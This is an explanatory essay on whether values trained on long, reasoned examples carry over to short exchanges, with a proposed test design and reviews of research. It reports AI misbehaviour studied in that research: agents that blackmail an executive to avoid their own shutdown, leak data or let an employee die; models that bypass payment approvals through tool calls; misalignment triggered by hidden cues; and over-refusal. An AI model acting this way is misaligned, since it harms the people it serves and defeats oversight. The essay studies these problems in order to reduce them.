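# Do Values Trained on Long, Reasoned Examples Carry Over to Short Exchanges, and the Reverse?

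## Elaborate and terse contexts, and what value training is

Value training aims to change what a language model treats as right or acceptable, such as honesty, care or refusing to do harm, rather than what it can do. Developers do it largely with example conversations, which can range from a one-line question with a bare answer to a long file of correspondence with a reasoned answer. People then send the trained model requests that differ from those examples in length and detail. Whether the model still behaves well is a question of generalisation, which is how a model acts in situations that its training did not contain.

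Suppose someone types "Get this supplier payment through without the second approval" into an empty chat window. The model is given no other information, not even the company or the amount.

Now the same sentence arrives late in a working day, after forty messages about invoices. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, which the model reads before the user's messages) has made the model an assistant to an accounts department. The model also has a tool, a function it can call to send a wire transfer, with a field for an approval ticket number. The worst it can do in the chat window is give bad advice, but here it can type "skip" into that field and send the money.

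One value can govern both cases even if the model responds differently in each. In the chat it might decline to help anyone get round the control and suggest asking the approver, while in the accounts department it would leave the transfer unsent and explain why. But if one of the forty messages shows that the finance director has waived the second approval, as the company's rules allow, the model should send the payment. The value governs both cases if the model's conduct changes with facts that bear on the value and stays the same when only the amount of surrounding material changes. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) built training tasks on a similar idea, using pairs of closely matched prompts that differ in one fact that changes what the model ought to do, such as whether the agent has proper authorisation.

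### What "elaborate" runs together

A context is elaborate when it holds a lot of material and terse when it holds little. The accounts department differs from the chat window in several ways, and researchers who write "long" may have varied any of them.

Elaborate and terse contexts differ most plainly in the length of the input. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step jobs with simulated tools, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting rate according to the results section. Neither shift is clearly due to the models' values. At the same length, Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless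 tasks fell to zero, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the new refusals.

A conversation can also be long because it has many turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models averaged 90% when the whole instruction came in one message and 65% when the same information was spread over several turns. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations. These experiments tested skill at coding and similar tasks, using models from early 2025. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes two models that were told in the first of 100 turns to express either more or less benevolence. The effect faded towards neutral as the conversation went on, but it came from a prompt, and a disposition trained into a model's weights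 may not fade in the same way. In the experiments of *Drift No More?* (2025), drift from the user's original instructions levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders of the goal lowered the level.

A model may give its reasons to the user in the answer, or write them for itself in a reasoning trace before the answer. Papers call both "reasoning". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that good reasoning in the training examples matters, but its examples contained no traces, so "reasoning" there means the explanation the user sees. The training examples of Zhang and colleagues did contain traces, which averaged about 2,200 tokens, compared with 500 for the answers. Those examples have a single turn and no tools, which makes them terse by one measure, but their long traces make them very elaborate by another.

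Many current models let the user turn off the trace, a setting known as thinking off, but this reduces thinking without eliminating it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote an average of 11,394 tokens on a competition mathematics test with thinking on and still wrote 4,062 with thinking off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode of such models as a softened form of thinking.

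In these measurements, a reasoning trace does not consistently make a model safer, even though it gives the model a chance to notice what it is about to do. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) compares four Qwen3 models on three safety benchmarks, and in all twelve comparisons the model misbehaved more with thinking on. The gap was widest for the 32-billion-parameter model, which misbehaved 30% of the time with thinking on and under 5% with it off. *SafeRBench* (2025), which tests the same family, reports that thinking increased risk for the smallest and largest models but reduced it for those in the middle. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) covers models that read images as well as text, and finds that they were consistently more vulnerable in thinking mode.

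The remaining difference is tools, where the evidence comes closest to the payment example. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, matching each plain chat request with versions in which the model had tools. Simple programs checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as leaving an approval field empty or filling it with a phrase like "skip_approval". Across five models, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. Qwen3-14B did worst, although it refused three quarters of the harmful requests in chat. The tool versions also changed the wording of the prompts by naming specific tools, so the effect cannot be attributed to having tools alone.

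The split can even occur within a single response. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found that all six models they tested sometimes declined a request in text while carrying it out through the accompanying tool call.

### How developers train values

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Value training mostly comes afterwards and uses one or more of three methods.

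Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstration data, which consists of example conversations in which the assistant behaves as intended. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the demonstrated answer more probable. It minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where π is the model's probability, x is the prompt, yₜ is the answer's token at position t, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the answer before it. The formula has no term for why the answer was good, so any reasons have to be in the text.

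The demonstrations often come from a model too. Zhang and colleagues put a statement of the model's intended values in its context, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and kept the best one. They then trained on that answer with the statement removed, which is a form of context distillation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts instead with people picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and training then reinforces the main model's answers that the preference model scores highly. Flaws in the preference model's judgement therefore affect what the main model learns. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried using their preference model to select good examples of an agent resisting temptation. It did worse than a language model simply instructed to check that the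 agent had resisted, and they think it was poor at judging proper behaviour in that setting.

Reinforcement learning can also use a grader that scores each answer against written criteria. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the higher-scoring ones. Each score was a product, R = R_rubric × R_spec, where R_rubric is the share of task-specific criteria the answer met and R_spec is the share of the developer's general principles it respected. A low value for either factor therefore lowered the whole score. The grader was given only the answer, not the reasoning trace.

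Those general principles come from a model spec, a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave and, usually, why. *SpecAlign* (2026) describes such specs as long, structured documents that cover different domains and levels of risk. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The spec used in *SIGMA*, which borrows from Anthropic's, has a rule against undermining legitimate human oversight. The stated reason is that training may have left the model with mistaken values it cannot detect, and people need to be able to find and correct them. A developer can train on the rule, the reason or both.

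### The agentic misalignment test

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, almost all of its safety data was ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues judge that this was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models acted as agents. The "agentic misalignment" test, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, exposed the gap. Many later experiments on value training use it as their measure.

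The model plays an email agent at a fictional company and has a goal to pursue. It learns from the mail that the company is about to replace it. In the blackmail scenario, it also learns that Kyle, who has authority over its shutdown, is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him, or it can answer its email and let the shutdown go ahead. In other scenarios, it can leak confidential data or let an employee die. Zhang and colleagues ran each of three scenarios 300 times and had another model judge whether each response took the harmful action. The misalignment rate is the share of responses that did.

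Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Spec Midtraining* that this setting is very different from the single-turn conversations they trained on. The input is long and involves tools, and to behave well the model has to accept its own replacement. The model also discovers the option of blackmail itself, so if it has only learned to turn down harmful requests, that training doesn't apply here.

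The rates from different papers look comparable and are not. Here is how often models took the harmful action before the training under study:

| Study | Model | Scenarios counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen 3.6-27B | blackmail, leaking, murder | 79% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | average over the test's scenarios | 68% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | average over the test's scenarios | 54% |
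| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | blackmail, research sabotage, framing for crimes | 22% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | an experimental Claude model | blackmail only | 65% |

Small details also change the misbehavior rate. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the agent in the story had a name other than Claude. Some newer models show no misbehavior to measure. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, reran two of the scenarios and found no harmful actions in any of 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompt, where the original work had reported rates of up to 96%. A zero has several possible explanations, including training on scenarios that closely resemble the test, which Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A result is therefore meaningful only when compared with the same model's rate before training, on the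 same version of the test. For this reason, the retained share, which is the improvement in the untrained kind of context divided by the improvement in the trained kind, measures each improvement against its own baseline.

### What each kind of training might teach

A developer who trains a model on elaborate examples, with full background and careful reasons, may hope that the reasons teach it a principle. Li and colleagues argue that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. For example, a model that understands what second approvals are for should not need a paragraph of ethics to handle a one-line request to skip one. Kutasov and colleagues lean towards this view. Their impression is that teaching principles can be more effective than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best.

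The rival expectation is that the model learns a procedure that takes space to carry out. The model in *SIGMA* was trained on traces that cited the spec, and it kept writing the spec's clause numbers and wording into its traces when the spec was not in the prompt. If its good conduct depends on that recitation, the conduct should not carry over to settings that call for an immediate short answer, because they leave no room to recite the spec.

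There is a similar disagreement about terse examples. A few thousand short refusals might build a reflex, which would need no deliberation and so might work as reliably on the forty-first message as on the first. Li and colleagues raise the related possibility that many explicit rules generalise better than explained values, because values may be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation.

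The opposing worry is that a long context may simply override the reflex. Short demonstrations leave open what the model should learn from them. One-line refusals to skip an approval could teach it to protect financial controls, but they could equally well teach it to decline when a stranger asks for something irregular, and that second lesson gives it little reason to refuse familiar colleagues in an accounts department. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training does not reach, the model falls back on its pretraining. It takes the email scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and continues as an AI in such a story would. Gupta and colleagues saw refusals give way once tools were introduced, which looks like this kind of override, but they tested finished models and did not control the examples from which those models had learned to refuse.

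## How to test whether values carry over

A developer who wants to know which of these expectations holds for a particular model should finalize the test before training the model. After training, it is too easy to choose prompts on which the model happens to do well.

The test needs two training sets that teach the same value judgements, one through elaborate examples and one through terse ones. The developer trains one copy of the model on each set, then runs both copies and the untrained model in both kinds of context. This two-by-two design yields four scores for the trained models and two baselines:

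| | Tested in elaborate contexts | Tested in terse contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | b(E) | b(T) |
| Trained on elaborate examples | s(E→E) | s(E→T) |
| Trained on terse examples | s(T→E) | s(T→T) |

Building matched training sets takes more than shortening the long examples. In the accounts department case, the finance director has waived the second approval, so the right answer is to send the payment. If the developer keeps only the last message and that answer, the short example teaches the model to skip approvals on request. The one-line version therefore has to mention the waiver.

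The two sets of examples should also differ in only one way. If the elaborate examples have longer inputs, reasoned answers and tools, and the behaviour fails to carry over to terse requests, any of the three could be responsible. Each difference needs its own two-by-two experiment. A developer who can run only one should test the difference that most separates the training data from what users will send.

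### The retained share

The retained share for training on elaborate examples is

R(E→T) = [s(E→T) − b(T)] / [s(E→E) − b(E)]

and swapping E and T gives the share for training on terse ones. A value of 1 means that the untrained kind of context improved as much as the trained kind. Zero means that it did not improve at all, and a negative value means that training made it worse. If the scores are rates of misbehaviour, the same formula works, because both differences change sign.

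Each context needs its own baseline because models rarely start from the same place in both. Suppose a model properly handles 85% of terse payment requests and 40% of elaborate ones before training, and training on elaborate examples raises these to 88% and 80%. The terse score rose 3 points and the elaborate score rose 40, so the share of the improvement that carried over is 3/40, or about 0.08. Comparing only the final scores would make the value appear to carry over completely, because the model does better on terse requests than on the elaborate ones it was trained on. Measuring both scores against the elaborate baseline would also overstate the share, giving 48/40, or 1.2.

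That low figure also needs care, because the terse score had only 15 points left to gain, and even a perfect terse score would have given a share of only 0.375. The remedy is to write harder terse cases until the untrained model has room to improve, and to publish the four underlying scores next to the ratio.

The ratio is also unstable when training barely improved the trained context, because the denominator is then close to zero. A rate near 50% measured over 300 runs, the number Zhang and colleagues used for each scenario, has a margin of error of nearly six points. If the improvement measured this way is only five points, dividing by it gives the developer almost no information.

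### Personas in chat and in email

A May 2026 replication of Open Character Training provides data. Maiya and colleagues introduced this public method in 2025 to give small open models a persona, such as sarcastic, remorseful or loving. The small model first learns to imitate answers from a stronger model that has a description of the persona in its prompt. It then trains on transcripts in which it reflects on its character or talks to a copy of itself for ten turns. Many of the personas are more like styles than values, but the same measurement would work for a value.

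Maiya and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise which of 11 personas had produced a text. They scored it with macro-F1, an average over the personas that rises when the classifier finds more of a persona's texts and falls when it wrongly attributes other texts to that persona. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.09.

The replication covered three models and ten of the personas. In the chat condition, each trained model answered 300 opening messages with no system prompt. In the agentic condition, the same model had a long system prompt with a list of tools, received a task from a user, and called simulated tools until it sent an email. The classifier was then run on the body of that email. The test therefore measures whether the effects of chat training carry over to a context with a longer prompt and tools.

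The classifier recognised the personas well in chat but scored only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails across the three models. The table shows what a score at each end of that range would mean for each model.

| Model | Chat score, original | Chat score, replication | Retained share if emails score 0.29 | Retained share if emails score 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
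| Gemma-3-4B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

Between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement carried over. These shares assume a baseline of 0.09 in both contexts. The untrained models scored at about chance on the emails, and they could hardly do better in chat, because an untrained model is the same whichever persona it is supposed to have.

The second stage of training helped in the emails as well. After the first stage alone, email scores were between 0.18 and 0.26. They also varied a good deal between personas, which an average over ten personas does not show.

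An email written by an agent differs from a chat answer in both setup and format, and a reader of the replication asked which mattered. The models might simply drop their character when they write emails. A follow-up gave the same models the system prompt without its agentic parts and asked them to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the gap came from the agentic setup, and a smaller part came from the email format.

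The follow-up also partly addresses the objection that the classifier, which was trained on chat answers, might be bad at classifying emails. Both versions of the follow-up used emails, so a classifier that is generally bad at emails can't explain the difference between the two versions.

### The format of the test

Questionnaires are a convenient way to test values in short exchanges, since each item is a sentence and a choice of labels. A developer could easily end up using multiple choice to test short exchanges and open answers to test long ones. A difference caused by the answer format could then be mistaken for a failure of values to carry over.

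*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the answer format can change the views a language model expresses. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B responded to the 62 propositions of a popular political questionnaire, first by multiple choice and then in free text, for example as a blog post, with ten wordings of each prompt. Both formats pressed the model to take a side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, which suggests that the format itself pushed the answers in one direction.

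Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers to different wordings contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice and on 13 in free text. Testers who use only one wording per case can therefore mistake an effect of phrasing for a value. Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models in the settings where people use them and limiting claims to those settings.

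Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of ranking ten basic values, such as power and benevolence, in eight open models. One was a pair of standard questionnaires. The other used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible answers that earlier human ratings had linked to particular values. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer and ranked the values accordingly.

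The two questionnaires agreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Their correlation with the ranking from realistic requests was only about 0.3, and it varied widely between models, from 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B on one questionnaire to slightly below zero for Qwen3-30B. People were more consistent, in that their questionnaire responses helped predict which of the answers they would identify with. The method is limited because it scores fixed answers, not what the models would write unprompted.

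How concrete a question is affects which values a model expresses, even when every question forces a choice. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' ratings of general statements with their choices in specific dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the models generally gave less priority to abstract values concerned with society at large, and more to personal agency, established practices and the welfare of people close at hand. Short questionnaire items are usually more abstract than detailed scenarios, so a test that compares the two varies concreteness as well as length.

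*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) is evidence that models have stable dispositions that could carry over. It examines what models did and how they wrote in a large collection of real agent runs, and it finds traits that held across tasks and across harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. These traits were differences between finished models, not the effects of a particular training set, but they show that behaviour can be consistent when it is measured consistently.

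The safest course is to use the same answer format in both contexts and to score what the model does. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) is a useful example, although its personas come from a prompt and not from training. It tests one trait at a time in everyday errands that never mention the trait, through survey choices, chat, actions on websites and the files an app leaves behind. In the payment example, a tester would check whether the money left the account in one version and whether the model explained how to evade the control in the other, without asking for its opinion of financial controls in either.

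### Cues from the training data

A model can also pass because the test leaves out something its behaviour depends on. The clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct begins to misbehave generally. For instance, models trained to write insecure code without saying so also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Developers can try to prevent this by mixing good examples in with the bad ones or by training on good examples afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies in *Conditional misalignment* and found that models could still misbehave when prompts resembled the bad data.

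The first experiment trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that were harmless except for the fish recipes, which contained a poisonous ingredient. The models were then asked pairs of questions unrelated to cooking, such as what to say to someone bored on a road trip and to someone bored on a fishing trip. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time to the fishing trip question and 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall.

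The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string, as if filling in a code template. This exposed misalignment that tests with plain questions would have largely missed. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

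Training on good data afterwards worked much better but did not fully remove the misalignment. The researchers first trained models on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time (roughly ten answers in 2,400, from two of the eight questions), about ten times as often as without the prompt. The effect is small, but it matters for testing because a few hundred questions without the coding prompt would be very unlikely to reveal the problem.

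A cue can trigger a behaviour even when the two have no sensible connection. In another experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler under a system prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with that prompt and never or almost never did without it. They also gave that name at substantial rates when the prompt told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters. When the prompt told them to be funny when roleplaying, models from some training runs never gave the name, while others gave it up to 90% of the time. A single training run can therefore give a misleading result, so the two-by-two needs several runs with different random seeds.

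Some of the test prompts need to share surface features with each part of the training data, including its topics, templates, system prompts and output formats. Any large training set can contain bad examples, and the damage they cause is most likely to show on prompts that resemble them.

For good behaviour, the same reasoning suggests adding test prompts that lack the features shared by the training examples. If every elaborate example took place in an accounts department and involved an approval ticket, the model may have learned to be careful only about approval tickets. A test set in a hospital pharmacy, with a different tool and no approval ticket, would help show whether it is careful more generally. Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether good values become tied to cues in this way, but there is no obvious reason why only bad ones would.

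### What to hold equal

The two training sets cannot match in both number of examples and amount of text. If an elaborate example averages 2,000 tokens and a terse one 100, matching the number of examples gives the elaborate set twenty times as much text, while matching the number of tokens gives the terse set twenty times as many examples. Since either choice favours one set, it is better to run both comparisons and trust a difference that appears in both. Which tokens to count depends on whether the prompt or the answer is elaborate. In supervised fine-tuning as defined above, only the answer's tokens enter the loss, so a longer prompt adds no training signal of its own, but a reasoned answer does.

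Equal verdicts are easier to check. Someone who has not seen the answers can label the cases in both sets, and the developer can drop any pair whose labels differ. This would catch the missing waiver in the payment example.

Answer length is harder to control, because the model trained on reasoned examples will usually write more. Graders often prefer longer answers, which can lead them to rate that model's values as better than they are. Having the grader judge only the decision or action helps, as does reporting average answer length with every score. Turning reasoning traces on or off can also change the result, so this setting should be the same in every cell of the design.

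The grader must also be equally accurate in long and short contexts. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that developers train and evaluate safety classifiers almost entirely on short text, and that the classifiers then miss harmful material in long inputs. Such a classifier would undercount misbehaviour in long contexts, making values trained on short exchanges appear to have carried over even if they hadn't. The developer can check for this by having people grade a sample from each context and comparing the grader's error rates on the two samples.

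A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, long or short, so over-refusal can make the retained share look perfect. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested a method that trains models on immediate refusals with a fixed reasoning trace, and the smallest Qwen3 model then refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in a standard test. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that many existing defences work mainly by making models more likely to refuse. Each context therefore also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and a score for how many the model fulfils.

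*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives an example of a good result on such a test. It compares agents trained only to succeed at tasks, agents that also had safety training, and the untrained model, in settings where an agent gains by breaking a restriction. On 24 new tasks with newly worded permissions, the safety-trained agents committed fewer of these violations than either of the others. They also made use of added permission when the wording gave it, and completed nearly as much legitimate work as the agents trained only for success. An agent that refused by reflex would also have committed few violations, but it would not have used the added permission or completed as much work.

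The last control concerns whether the model can tell that it is being tested. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire items contain far more words that let a model recognise which value is being measured than realistic requests do. When they rewrote the items to make the target less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. If the terse prompts look more like a test than the elaborate ones, or the reverse, a difference in the model's answers may reflect only that. The developer can show the model the prompts from both contexts in a separate conversation, ask what each seems designed to measure, and rewrite those whose purpose it identifies. This will not catch a model that recognises a test without saying so.

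### How close anyone has come

No published study appears to have used the full design with all these controls. The closest is *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which varies the length of the input. Its training examples each combine a long document with a question and a safe answer, and average about 41,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues also made a short version with the same questions and answers but no documents. They trained two models on each version, mixed half and half with general long-document data, and tested them on long and short safety benchmarks.

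| Model | Training | Short tests | Long test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | none | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | short version | 44.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | long version | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 33.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | short version | 45.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | long version | 55.5 | 63.7 |

Short training raised LLaMA's score by 7.2 points on the long test and 3.1 on the short tests, so its retained share from short to long is 2.3. Qwen's is 0.66. From long to short, the shares are 1.2 for LLaMA and 1.8 for Qwen. Shares this far above 1 suggest that the long and short tests have different scales, so a one-point gain on one isn't equivalent to a one-point gain on the other.

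Comparing the two versions of the training on the same long test avoids this problem. On that test, the short version produced 64% of the long version's improvement for LLaMA and 62% for Qwen. On the short tests, the long version did better than the short version by about ten points in both models. Because the short data delivered a little under two thirds of the benefit on the long test, the figures support a weaker claim than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that safety in long contexts cannot come from short safety data plus general long data.

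Even that estimate is uncertain. The general long-document data may account for some of the improvement, and the researchers did not train a model on that data alone to check. When they mixed the same general data with two older sets of short safety data, scores on the long test changed by −0.6 to +3.2 points, so the general data probably explains only part of the 7 to 8 points gained with the short version. The long test was also multiple choice, while the training examples had open answers. In some tasks the harmful material was in the document, so removing the document may have left a safe answer with nothing to respond to.

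On the short tests, LLaMA's score rose from 5.9 to 33.7 on a benchmark of harmful questions strengthened with attack techniques, but fell by half a point on the other benchmark. The researchers checked that the model kept its general abilities, but they did not measure over-refusal, so some of the 27.8-point gain may come from refusals that the model would also give to harmless questions.

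## Training on answers that explain their reasons

Unlike Huang and colleagues, who varied how much a model had to read, Kutasov and colleagues varied what it wrote in response. They found that a model learned far more from examples of good conduct when the answers gave good reasons for that conduct. They measured the gains in long agentic scenarios, so the results are only indirect evidence about short exchanges.

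### Showing the right conduct

Kutasov and colleagues experimented on Claude Sonnet 4, which initially had a misalignment rate of 22% across the three test scenarios. They first trained it on honeypots much like the test scenarios. A honeypot tempts an agent with an unethical way to reach its goal, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. A judge model discarded the transcripts in which the agent chose the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%.

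The researchers then used context distillation, sampling new answers with an extra paragraph in the system prompt. The paragraph that worked best described an agent that thinks carefully about its role, admits uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to people. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. In a shorter account, Kutasov and colleagues describe this step as rewriting the answers, but the full report describes sampling new ones.

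Two excerpts from the training data show the difference. In one, sampled without the extra paragraph, an agent that assesses damaged fishing boats writes mostly about its goals and a rival system's safety record. It then rules out sabotage in a sentence or two because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the other, sampled with the paragraph, an agent works through its obligations, notes that changing performance data would be falsification, and plans to object openly to an unfair metric. Both agents behave properly and give some reason, so the comparison is between brief and fuller ethical reasoning.

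### Advising someone else

A dataset that resembles the test this closely can lower the score without improving the model much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight.

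In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. The request is over 200 words long and the answer is over 500. The model has no tools and takes no action. It declines to pick a new threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approvals instead.

The pipeline for these examples has six steps:

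1. Divide Anthropic's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it, for instance by cutting background that a real user would leave out.
5. Sample an answer, using a system prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
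6. Show Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

The researchers also ran the pipeline without step 4 and without step 6:

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None of the data below | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for correct conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
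| Honeypots, with fuller ethical reasoning (about 29 million) | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps (3 million) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite (step 4) | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the answer rewrite (step 6) | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of conduct. Dropping the prompt rewrite made a difference no larger than the margin of error, while dropping the answer rewrite removed nearly all the benefit.

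All these datasets had thinking off, so the reasons are those given to the user, and the results do not cover training on reasoning traces. The transfer is from chat with long, reasoned answers to agentic tasks with long inputs and tools. Kutasov and colleagues do not report how much the model's advice improved, so we cannot calculate what share of that improvement carried over.

Three scenarios also leave many kinds of behaviour untested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as agents.

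### Why a reason can narrow the lesson

A training answer that refuses, without giving a reason, to skip the second approval on a supplier payment fits many rules, including one against helping with payments at all. If the answer also explains that a second approval stops one person from sending out company money unchecked, it no longer fits most of those rules. A rule based on that reason also covers a request to split an invoice into two smaller ones that each need only one signature, although the wording is completely different.

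Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, put this idea into mathematics. They consider a learner that sees the reasoning behind each training answer but has to get only the answers right afterwards. For two candidate rules h₁ and h₂, they define

I(h₁, h₂) = −log P[h₁ and h₂ give the same reasoning and the same answer]

where P is the probability over the inputs. The higher the value, the faster examples tell the two rules apart. To get the error rate below ε, a learner that sees only answers needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε. With the reasoning, the number is proportional to 1/I, where I is the lowest value for any rule that differs from the correct one on more than a share ε of answers.

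Suppose a keyword rule gives the correct verdict on 98% of payment requests. Verdicts alone separate it from the correct rule slowly, because −log 0.98 is only about 0.02. If the two rules share both verdict and reasoning on only 10% of requests, the value is −log 0.10, or about 2.3, which is more than a hundred times as high. The theory assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so it can explain why a learner might find the right rule sooner, but not whether that rule will carry over to shorter exchanges.

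When two rules give the same answer on every training example, the answers alone can't show which rule is intended, however many examples there are. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested such a case in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to pick the odd one out of four objects in a simulated room. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Other agents were also trained to predict sentences that explained the correct choice by one feature, such as shape, and they chose by that feature in the test more than 85% of the time.

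Those agents learned to produce explanations rather than read them, and the test did not require any. This suggests that a reason can shape the choice itself, even when nobody asks for the reason. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports the same effect in agents that learned without acting for themselves, a setup closer to supervised fine-tuning. Both results come from small agents in artificial worlds with a handful of features, and a value can be interpreted in far more ways than "choose by shape".

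### Refusals with and without reasons

Language models show a similar pattern when they learn to refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took 256 answers to harmful requests and separated the stock refusal ("I can't help with that") from the reasons that followed. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions, trained four base models on each mixture, and tested them with harmful questions and with harmless ones that look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two benchmarks for each kind of question.

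| Training answers to harmful requests | Average length (characters) | Harmless requests fulfilled | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 89 | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 457 | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Reasons only | 361 | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| One sentence of reasons | 98 | 74%, 65% | 2%, 5% |

The model that learned from reasons alone was much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, but it gave a few more harmful answers on one benchmark. Putting the reasons after a stock refusal did not help this model, probably because a model writes its answer from left to right and has already refused by the time it reaches the reasons. When Kim and Kim moved the refusal to the end of the training answers, the model fulfilled 60% and 54% of the harmless requests.

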